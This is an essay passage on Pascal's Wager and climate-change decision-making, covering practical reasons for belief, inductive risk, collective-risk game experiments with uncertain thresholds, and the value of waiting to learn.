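The French writer Voltaire called the Wager "indecent and childish", because talk of winnings and losses did not suit so grave a subject. He also objected, correctly, that having an interest in believing in something does not prove that it exists, but Pascal never said that it did. Franklin replies that Voltaire ignores Pascal's point that everyone has to choose. Voltaire's objection does apply to a convert who later treats his own conviction as evidence. If holy water and masses produce belief whether or not there is a God, by Bayes's rule the convert's belief should not change the odds that God exists.

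James objects in *On the Will to Believe* that a faith adopted "after such a mechanical calculation" would lack "the inner soul of faith's reality". He adds that if we were in God's place, we would probably take particular pleasure in denying such believers their reward. In terms of the decision table, believing for the sake of the reward may not earn it. Pascal could answer that the calculation only gets the doubter started, and that the faith he ends up with may be sincere.

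James quotes the English mathematician William Clifford, who held that believing anything without enough evidence is "wrong always, everywhere, and for every one", and finds this too strict. James argues that our feelings may decide between two hypotheses if the evidence can't and the choice is live, forced and momentous. A choice is live if both hypotheses have some appeal to the person choosing, and momentous if the stakes are high and there will be no second chance. It is forced if there is no third option. The choice between going out with or without an umbrella is not forced, James says, because you can stay at home.

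The choice of whether to cut emissions is forced, and it may well be momentous. But James's rule doesn't let anyone choose a belief about what is causing the warming, because evidence can decide that question. How people would fare at 6°C is harder to establish, but a person can give disaster a 10% chance and act on that without either believing or disbelieving that it will happen. James would object that leaving a question open is itself a decision, with the same risk of missing the truth. This is a serious point about religion, where the reward may go only to believers, but a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whatever anyone believes.

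Mougin and Sober (1994), in *Betting against Pascal's Wager*, ask when and why we should base our beliefs only on evidence. They think only one traditional objection to the Wager succeeds, namely that Pascal doesn't justify his theological assumptions about what God would be like and whom God would reward. Pascal holds these assumptions fixed and asks the reader to choose a belief for its benefits. As Bartha and Pasternack (2018) explain, Sober later argued that if we allow practical reasons for belief, Pascal doesn't apply them widely enough. The assumptions are beliefs too, so an unbeliever might keep his unbelief and decide, for peace of mind, that any God who exists doesn't object to unbelievers.

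Practical reasons for belief would be just as hard to control in the climate debate. A coal miner whose friends all reject the mainstream view would have a strong reason to reject it too, since agreeing with them makes life easier and one person's opinion has almost no effect on the temperature. Someone who works for an environmental charity would have an equally strong reason to accept it, though neither reason has any bearing on how carbon dioxide affects the climate.

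### Supporting a policy without believing the forecast

Pascal avoids these objections in the fragment after the Wager, where he observes that people go on sea voyages and fight battles without being certain of the outcome, and that we reasonably work for tomorrow although we may not live to see it. This reasoning is much closer to the usual argument for climate policy than his advice about holy water.

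"Nobody believes her house will burn down next year," Rendall writes, yet most of us think it sensible to buy fire insurance. A homeowner can buy it while believing, correctly, that she will probably never make a claim. As with the two fire advisers, a small chance of a large loss is enough to justify the premium.

A sceptic can support a carbon tax in the same way. On van der Ploeg and Rezai's figures, even someone who is 80% confident that emissions do not cause warming should favour a low tax if it costs little to collect. This person could tell a pollster that climate scientists are probably wrong and then vote for the tax without contradiction.

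Acting as if the most likely theory were certain can be a mistake, though people often assume they should do it. Rendall illustrates this with an imagined US senator deciding whether to vote for the 2003 war in Iraq. One adviser says that Saddam Hussein has weapons of mass destruction and is likely to use them, and the senator gives this a credence of 40%. The senator gives 30% each to a second adviser's theory, that Saddam has the weapons but other countries can deter him, and a third's, that he has none and other countries can stop him from getting any. The first theory is the most credible, but there is a 60% chance that one of the others is right and the war would be a mistake.

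A climate sceptic can make the same error. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that warming will be harmless, a 30% chance that it will do moderate harm and a 30% chance that it will do severe harm. Harmless warming is the most likely of the three outcomes, but this person still puts the chance of some harm at 60%.

Even a theory that is very probably true can be a bad guide to action. In another of Rendall's examples, a doctor is treating a patient with moderate acne. One drug will relieve the acne without curing it. The other has a 90% chance of clearing it up and a 10% chance of killing the patient. The second drug would probably turn out better, but the doctor obviously should not prescribe it.

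Bergkamp asks whether decision theory can help a rational person "decide whether to believe in climate catastrophe". It can't, but a government can choose a climate policy without deciding whether to believe in catastrophe. He also says that how ambitious climate policies are depends partly on citizens' belief in catastrophe. This may well be true of elections, but voters who will pay for protection only once they believe in the catastrophe are applying a stricter test than they do when they insure their houses, which they don't expect to burn down.

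### Haller's prudential argument

In *Apocalypse Soon*, Haller (2002) starts his case for precaution from models of global systems that predict catastrophe if certain human activities continue. He accepts that such models can show only possible futures, not probable ones. Some people argue that we have an ethical obligation to avoid catastrophe, whatever we must sacrifice to do so. Haller finds much merit in this argument but expects that it will not persuade some readers. He therefore offers them a prudential argument, parallel to those of Pascal and James, that does not require them to find the models convincing.

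This is a good argument for someone who is undecided. The choice is forced in James's sense, because a government that waits for better models continues the dangerous activity. Haller also recommends precautions rather than belief, so Voltaire's and James's objections to believing for gain do not apply to his argument.

His argument is less effective against someone who thinks the models are almost certainly wrong. James imagines a similar case, in which the Mahdi, a redeemer whom many Muslims expect, writes a letter promising infinite happiness to anyone who acknowledges him. "His logic would be that of Pascal," James writes, but it would not move James's audience, because for them the hypothesis is dead.

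If precautions cost 1% of a person's income and would prevent a disaster that would take half of it, they are worth taking at any credence in the disaster above 2%. For someone earning $60,000, the precautions cost $600. If her credence is 5%, she doesn't believe the models, but the precautions are worth $1,500 to her, so she should pay. If her credence is one in 10,000, they are worth only $3. Haller would be right that she has a prudential reason for precaution, but that reason is far too weak to justify the cost.

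If the models show only that disaster is possible, we can't use them to decide which of these credences is reasonable. Haller could reply that the loss would be so enormous that it justifies the precautions even at the lower credence. But he would then face the same difficulty as Pascal's mugging, and anyone could argue against the precautions by citing an equally enormous rival catastrophe.

A credence near zero may still be a mistake. James says that whether a hypothesis is live depends on the person considering it, and that prejudice, imitation and partisanship help determine which hypotheses are dead for us. Someone who gives the models one chance in 10,000 of being right because all his friends laugh at them has no good reason for that figure. To correct it, he needs evidence about the models, or a reminder of how seldom anyone can be 99.99% sure about something as complicated as the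 climate, rather than a more vivid description of the disaster.

### When the stakes affect what scientists accept

Some philosophers think the stakes also have a proper place within science. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner said we would want much more confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

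Suppose engineers are 95% confident that the sea will not flood a piece of land in the next fifty years. Raising the ground would cost $1 million and prevent any damage. A flood would do $2 million of damage to a car park on the land, or $100 million to a hospital. An owner who wrongly accepts that there will be no flood saves the $1 million but suffers the damage. If the owner wrongly rejects the claim, the $1 million is wasted.

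| | Net loss from wrongly accepting "no flood" | Loss from wrongly rejecting it | Confidence needed to accept it | Engineers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Car park** | $1 million | $1 million | 50% | 95% |
| **Hospital** | $99 million | $1 million | 99% | 95% |

The confidence needed is the first loss divided by the sum of the two, which is another version of the threshold formula. The engineers' 95% confidence is enough for the car park but not for the hospital. The higher stakes raise the threshold, but the chance of a flood is 5% in both cases. Refusing to accept that the hospital is safe doesn't mean accepting that it will flood.

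The stakes also affect how much research is worth doing. Without further study, the hospital should spend $1 million on raising the ground. A study that settled the question would leave only a 5% chance of having to spend that money, so it would be worth up to $950,000. The owner of the car park should pay no more than $50,000 for the same study.

Pascal also thought that some questions deserve more investigation than others. He was content to leave Copernicus's theory unexamined, but said that whether the soul is mortal matters to our whole life. He compared people who neglect this question to a prisoner who has one hour to find out whether a judge has sentenced him, which is enough time to get the sentence overturned, but who spends it playing cards.

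Inductive risk may explain part of the argument over whether climate science is "settled". People who fear ruinous policies will want stronger evidence before they accept that warming is dangerous. Those who fear ruinous warming will accept that on weaker evidence, but will want more before they accept that warming is safe. The two groups could therefore disagree about what scientists have established even if they agreed on every probability.

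The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. He argued that they should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people combine that probability with the consequences of being wrong. One hypothesis can matter to many decisions. We need more confidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus if we plan to give it to children than if we plan to give it to animals, so there is no single level of confidence at which scientists should accept the hypothesis. In the flood example, the engineers can give both owners the 95% figure and let each decide what to do. The IPCC does something similar when it attaches words such as "likely" to ranges of probability.

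Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% must first accept that 95% is the right figure. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim about that confidence.

The philosopher Heather Douglas raised a harder problem in 2000: scientists have to make judgments long before they have a probability to report. One of her examples is a study of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, caused liver cancer in rats. Pathologists who later examined the same liver slides disagreed about which showed cancer. Suppose that 20 of 100 slides clearly show cancer and another 10 are borderline. The cancer rate is 30% if the pathologist counts the borderline slides and 20% if not. Counting them may lead to needless regulation, while leaving them out may lead regulators to permit a dangerous level of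 dioxin.

In this case the researchers could publish both rates, which would preserve much of Jeffrey's proposal. But a large climate assessment involves so many of these judgments that no reader could follow every combination. Jeffrey's division of labour is a good aim, but scientists can achieve it only in part.

Douglas also argues that scientists may consider the consequences of error when deciding how much evidence to require, but must not treat those consequences as evidence. For example, a pathologist who fears dioxin may require stronger evidence before calling a slide healthy, but must not report a tumour just because a high cancer rate would lead to stricter rules.

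### Confusing the stakes with the evidence

It is a mistake to infer that a danger is real because it would be terrible. The writer in The Federalist is right that "imagination and speculation are not probability". A campaigner might begin by arguing that even a 5% chance of collapse justifies a carbon tax, and end up talking as if the collapse were certain. The $100 million of damage a flood would do to the hospital is a good reason to raise the ground, but it does not make a flood any more likely. Extreme outcomes are often less probable than moderate ones, as 6°C of warming is less probable than 3°C.

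Opponents of climate policy can make the same mistake about the harm it might do. Someone who thinks the policy would bring tyranny has a reason to oppose it, but no reason to doubt that carbon dioxide warms the planet.

The opposite mistake is to infer that a danger is unreal because the argument for acting on it resembles a wager. The critic in First Things calls Krugman's argument "a straightforward, old-school version of Pascal's Wager" and then dismisses global warming as an incompetent religion. If the comparison is fair and Krugman's argument fails, readers have one less reason to act, but catastrophe is just as likely as before. The critic also concedes that Weitzman's own work is "more complex and intelligent" than a newspaper column could show, so a flaw in Krugman's summary need not be a flaw in Weitzman's argument.

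## One person's bet and a shared, repeated decision

Pascal's bettor stakes only his own life, and he can win whatever his neighbours do. A government spends its taxpayers' money on climate policy, mostly to protect people who live in other countries or have not been born, and it can't limit warming much unless other governments act too. Bergkamp therefore expects countries to leave the expense to one another. Governments can also revise a climate policy as they learn, whereas Pascal's bettor finds out only after death whether he was right.

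### Why agreeing on the bet is not enough

Suppose ten identical countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 4. Each cut prevents 10 of damage, spread evenly, so every country gains 1 from it. The table shows one country's net gain:

| | The other nine cut | The other nine do not |
|---|---|---|
| **This country cuts** | 10 − 4 = 6 | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| **This country holds back** | 9 | 0 |

Holding back is better by 3 in both columns, so it dominates. If all ten countries reason this way, each gets 0 instead of the 6 it could have had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

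Countries may be unsure whether emissions do this damage. If they all give it a probability of *p*, a cut brings the world an expected benefit of 10*p*, and joint action is worth its cost when *p* is above 40%. A country acting alone expects to gain only *p*, which is less than the cost of 4 even if *p* is 1. A sceptical government that raises its estimate of *p* from 30% to 90% therefore has a good reason to want a treaty, but still has no self-interested reason to cut emissions without one.

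Bigger stakes can change this. If each cut prevented 50 of damage, a country's own share would be 5 and it would act alone. In the original example, a bloc that suffered half of the world's damage would also act alone, and so would a country whose cuts also brought it cleaner air worth more than 3. Climate negotiations are not always a prisoner's dilemma. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) cites an analysis by DeCanio and Fremstad, who found that talks between two players can take several forms depending on the payoffs, including one with no conflict.

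Repeating the decision also helps. A country that holds back this year gains 3, but it loses 6 next year if the others respond by giving up their own cuts. That threat is hard to believe, because carrying it out would also hurt the others. A trade penalty of more than 3 on any country that holds back would work better, provided the others are willing to impose it.

### Who pays and who benefits

The dilemma arises because each country counts only its own gains. A government that cared equally about everyone would see a benefit of 10 for a cost of 4 and would cut emissions whatever the others did. But its reason would be moral, whereas Pascal's prudential argument appeals only to the reader's own interests.

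A sceptical taxpayer may object to paying for someone else's wager. Pascal's unbeliever can walk away from the bet, but a citizen who thinks the climate scientists are wrong still has to pay the carbon tax. The usual answer is that a farmer born in 2060 hasn't agreed to the sceptic's gamble either, and can't vote against it. I​f the sceptic is wrong, much of the loss falls on people like the farmer, whereas an unbeliever who is wrong about God has mainly harmed himself. That complaint is stronger than the taxpayer's, at least when the tax is modest.​

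If the world economy keeps growing, many of the people whom climate policy protects will be richer than the people who pay for it. A poor family that gives up cheap fuel today may be subsidising people who will be better off than they are. This is a good reason to put most of the cost on those who can afford it.

### A target that everyone has to reach

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether people would pay to avoid a shared loss. They put students into groups of six and gave them €40 each. Over ten rounds, each student could put €0, €2 or €4 per round into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about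 climate change.

An equal share of the target is €20 each. The middle columns of the table follow from the rules:

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Expected savings if nobody pays | Savings if everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |

The failures at 10% are not evidence of selfishness. These students were right not to pay, because paying would have cost them more than it was worth, just as a person with a low credence is right to decline any finite wager. At 50% the two options were equally good. Only the 90% groups had a clear financial reason to pay, since success would leave them with five times as much on average, but half of those groups still failed.

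Later groups have often done better. In *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, which also used a target of 120, the control groups averaged 121.88 tokens. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that letting players share their mood and expectations improved results but did not affect the committed free riders. It suggests that negotiators may achieve more by building on existing goodwill than by trying to persuade sceptics.

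### Uncertainty about where the danger begins

Milinski's students knew exactly how much they had to raise, but nobody knows exactly how much warming is dangerous. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how much this uncertainty matters by putting 400 students into groups of ten. Each student had 20 poker chips to contribute or keep. Ten cost €0.10 each to contribute and ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05, representing the benefit of limiting gradual warming. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost a further sum, representing a catastrophe. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

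| What the students knew | Average group contribution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 150 chips needed, loss of €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss |
| 150 chips needed, loss of €10–20 | 156 | 10 of 10 avoided it |
| 100–200 chips needed, loss of €15 | 77 | None avoided it |
| 100–200 chips needed, loss of €10–20 | 80 | None avoided it |

Uncertainty about the threshold destroyed cooperation, although uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. The payoffs explain why. With a known threshold of 150, a student who expected the others to contribute 135 chips could prevent a €15 loss by adding 15, at a cost of €6. With a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowered the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That was worth 15 cents to the student, plus the 5 cents that every chip paid each student, but an expensive chip cost €1. The same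 chip was worth €2 to the group, so the students were back in a prisoner's dilemma.

They also became less reliable. When the threshold was uncertain but the loss was known, the average proposal was 166 chips and the average pledges added up to 158, but the groups contributed only 77. In real climate policy, too, the world's stated temperature goal is more ambitious than countries' pledges, which are more ambitious than their policies. Uncertainty about the threshold may be part of the reason, but countries may also fall short because of elections, wars or expensive energy.

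By the same arithmetic, cooperation should return once the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15.8 chips. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, a chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points and is worth €1.55 to the person who contributes it. If it lies between 140 and 160, a chip is worth only €0.80.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found almost exactly this pattern. When the threshold range was 145 to 155, four groups out of ten guaranteed that they would avoid catastrophe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When the range was 140 to 160, every group failed. The study included 500 students, but its results for a known threshold and for the widest range match the 2012 figures. The groups in those two conditions are therefore probably the same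 ones, and the new evidence comes from the narrower ranges.

The newest replication is less clear-cut. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, recruited 750 people online and put them into groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens and would lose 90% of whatever remained if the group missed its threshold. There were 25 groups in each condition:

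| Threshold | Groups that contributed at least the average threshold |
|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 100% |
| 50–150 tokens | 80% |
| 150 tokens | 64% |
| 100–200 tokens | 28% |

Uncertainty clearly reduced success at the higher threshold. At the lower threshold, the difference in success was of borderline statistical significance, and uncertainty did not reduce contributions. Certainty also helped less than it had for the German students, since more than a third of the groups missed a known target of 150 tokens. Contributing an equal share of that target left each player with only 10 tokens, compared with 4 if nobody contributed. With a target of 100, players who contributed equally could keep 20, so they had much more to gain from success.

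### What the games can show about governments

An experimenter can change one feature of a game and hold everything else fixed, which nobody can do with a climate summit. These experiments are therefore good evidence that an uncertain threshold can undermine cooperation even among people who understand the danger. But they are a poor guide to how often governments will succeed, because a student risking €20 doesn't have to answer to voters or coal companies, and because Hurlstone and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to match the numbers in a game to those in the real climate.

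The players also started with equal wealth, unlike countries. In the rerun, players received unequal amounts, between €20 and €60. The paper's title describes the result as an "unjust effort distribution", in which the poorer players bore too much of the burden.

A more serious limitation is that the players who paid also stood to benefit. In that respect they were more like Pascal's bettor than a government. Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues changed this in a 2013 experiment, and every group missed the target when the reward for success would come decades later and be spread over many other people.

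The real climate may not have a single threshold, either. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that tipping points are too uncertain and abstract to be useful triggers for action. If harm grows with each tenth of a degree, governments are in the first game, the one with the ten countries, and more precise science will not make that game easier. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricts trade with countries that stay out.

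### Waiting to learn

Suppose governments can already act together and need only decide when to start. They think there is a 50% chance that warming is dangerous, and they will learn the truth in twenty years. Dangerous warming would do 100 units of damage if nobody ever acted. Cutting emissions costs 30 units whether it begins now or later, but if the danger is real, waiting twenty years does 20 units of permanent damage. Governments could also make a modest start, spending 8 units now and the remaining 22 only if the danger proves real. Assume this reduces the permanent damage from 20 units to 4.

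| | Cost if warming is dangerous | Cost if it is harmless | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never act** | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| **Act fully now** | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Wait, then decide** | 30 + 20 = 50 | 0 | 25 |
| **Start modestly, then decide** | 8 + 22 + 4 = 34 | 8 | 21 |

Waiting beats full action here, even though there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, because it gives governments a 50% chance of saving the whole 30. Pascal's bettor can't gain in this way by waiting. He may convert late in life, but he will have learned nothing decisive by then, and he could die first.

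The case for waiting depends heavily on two of these numbers, the permanent damage from delay and the chance of learning the truth in time. If delay did no lasting harm, waiting would have an expected cost of only 15, but if the damage were more than 30, acting fully now would be better. If the twenty years pass without an answer, governments face the same even odds and have to act anyway, at an expected cost of 30 + 10 = 40. Waiting is therefore better than full action only if the chance of getting an answer is above two thirds.

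That is a lot to expect of climate research. The standard range for climate sensitivity hardly changed for four decades before it narrowed. Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Deep and persistent climate uncertainty*, expect major surprises and think the uncertainty will last. Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, are a little more hopeful. They find that learning is slow overall, but the fat tail of extreme outcomes shrinks.

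The modest start does better in the example because it costs little and prevents most of the permanent damage. It would be worse than waiting if it prevented less than 8 of the 20 in permanent damage. Real governments have more options, since they can set a carbon price at any level and change it later.

### Irreversible harm and irreversible spending

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends early action by comparing it to buying a financial option, which gives an investor the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later at a price fixed today. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that when a harm can't be undone and we expect to learn more about it, we should be willing to pay to keep our choices open. In the example, the 8 spent on a modest start buys such an option.

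Spending can be irreversible too, as Sunstein recognises. A country that closes its coal plants and builds wind farms can't get its money back if the warming turns out to be harmless. Pindyck (2020), in *What We Know and Don't Know About Climate Change*, concludes that these sunk costs are a reason to delay, that the permanence of the damage is a reason to act sooner, and that theory alone can't determine which effect is larger. In the example, if governments could recover all of the 30 after learning that the cuts were unnecessary, acting fully now would have an expected cost of 15 and would be the best policy. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't determine whether to act now or wait, and Sunstein's argument supports paying only a reasonable price for the option.

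Sceptics sometimes cite economists who stress learning as if they had recommended waiting. Bergkamp, for example, presents Gary Yohe and Richard Tol as favouring research over huge spending on prevention. In *Precaution and a Dismal Theorem*, Yohe and Tol want scientists to study what could trigger a catastrophe and monitor how close the trigger is. But they also recommend modest emissions cuts well in advance if the catastrophe could be reversed, and earlier and stricter cuts if it couldn't. If it is both irreversible and unavoidable, they write, "we should enjoy the good times while they last". One of their examples is the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north. Its collapse could happen within decades of being triggered, and recovery could take as long as a century, if it happened at all.

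They also mock the idea that learning is worth any sacrifice. If better information about extreme warming had infinite value, they point out, we should burn as much coal as we can, as fast as we can, to get a clearer signal.

In *Lessons for mitigation from the foundations of monetary policy*, Yohe (2007) compares climate policy with the work of a central bank, which sets interest rates without waiting for new figures and changes them as the figures arrive. Nordhaus hopes that governments will change course as they learn, which likewise requires them to have some policies to correct.

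In 2012 sixteen scientists wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that a fifty-year delay in acting on climate change would have no serious consequences. Nordhaus replied in *The New York Review of Books* that his own research showed the opposite. He put the cost of waiting at $2.3 trillion in 2005 prices, or $4.1 trillion when adjusted to the prices and economy of 2012. The economist David Friedman answered that this was only about $48 billion a year over the rest of the century, in a world that produced about $85 trillion a year (NCPA's *Should We Act Now or Wait on Global Warming?* prints both statements).

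Friedman's figure is less than 0.06% of output, so on these numbers delay looks like a mistake but hardly a disaster. His division understates the annual cost, though, if the $4.1 trillion is a present value, as totals of this kind usually are. Spread over 85 years at an interest rate of 4%, it would come to about $170 billion a year, or 0.2% of output, which is still small. The stronger case against a long delay rests on the chance of much worse damage than Nordhaus's central estimate, and on the risk that the answer will come too late.

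### Can better science bring countries together?

Learning might also help with the problem set aside above, because players cooperate when they know where the dangerous threshold is. A government might reasonably hope that scientists will one day locate such a threshold precisely enough to make a treaty easy.

*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) models a population whose members can pay to find out the threshold before deciding whether to contribute. Groups were more successful when this information was cheap and less successful when it was expensive. It was worth buying only if it cost much less than contributing, because its only use was to help people contribute when it mattered and keep their money when it didn't.

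Hurlstone and colleagues tested the hope more directly by giving some groups a warning halfway through the game. In their earlier experiment, a warning that cut the uncertainty by 70% had no effect, while one that cut it by 90% more than doubled the chance of avoiding catastrophe. In the new experiment, players also learned from the warning that their group would need about 150 tokens instead of about 100. They responded by contributing much more, but only 28% of groups reached 150 after the less precise warning and 36% after the more precise one. Of the groups that faced the higher, uncertain threshold from the start and got no warning, 28% reached 150.
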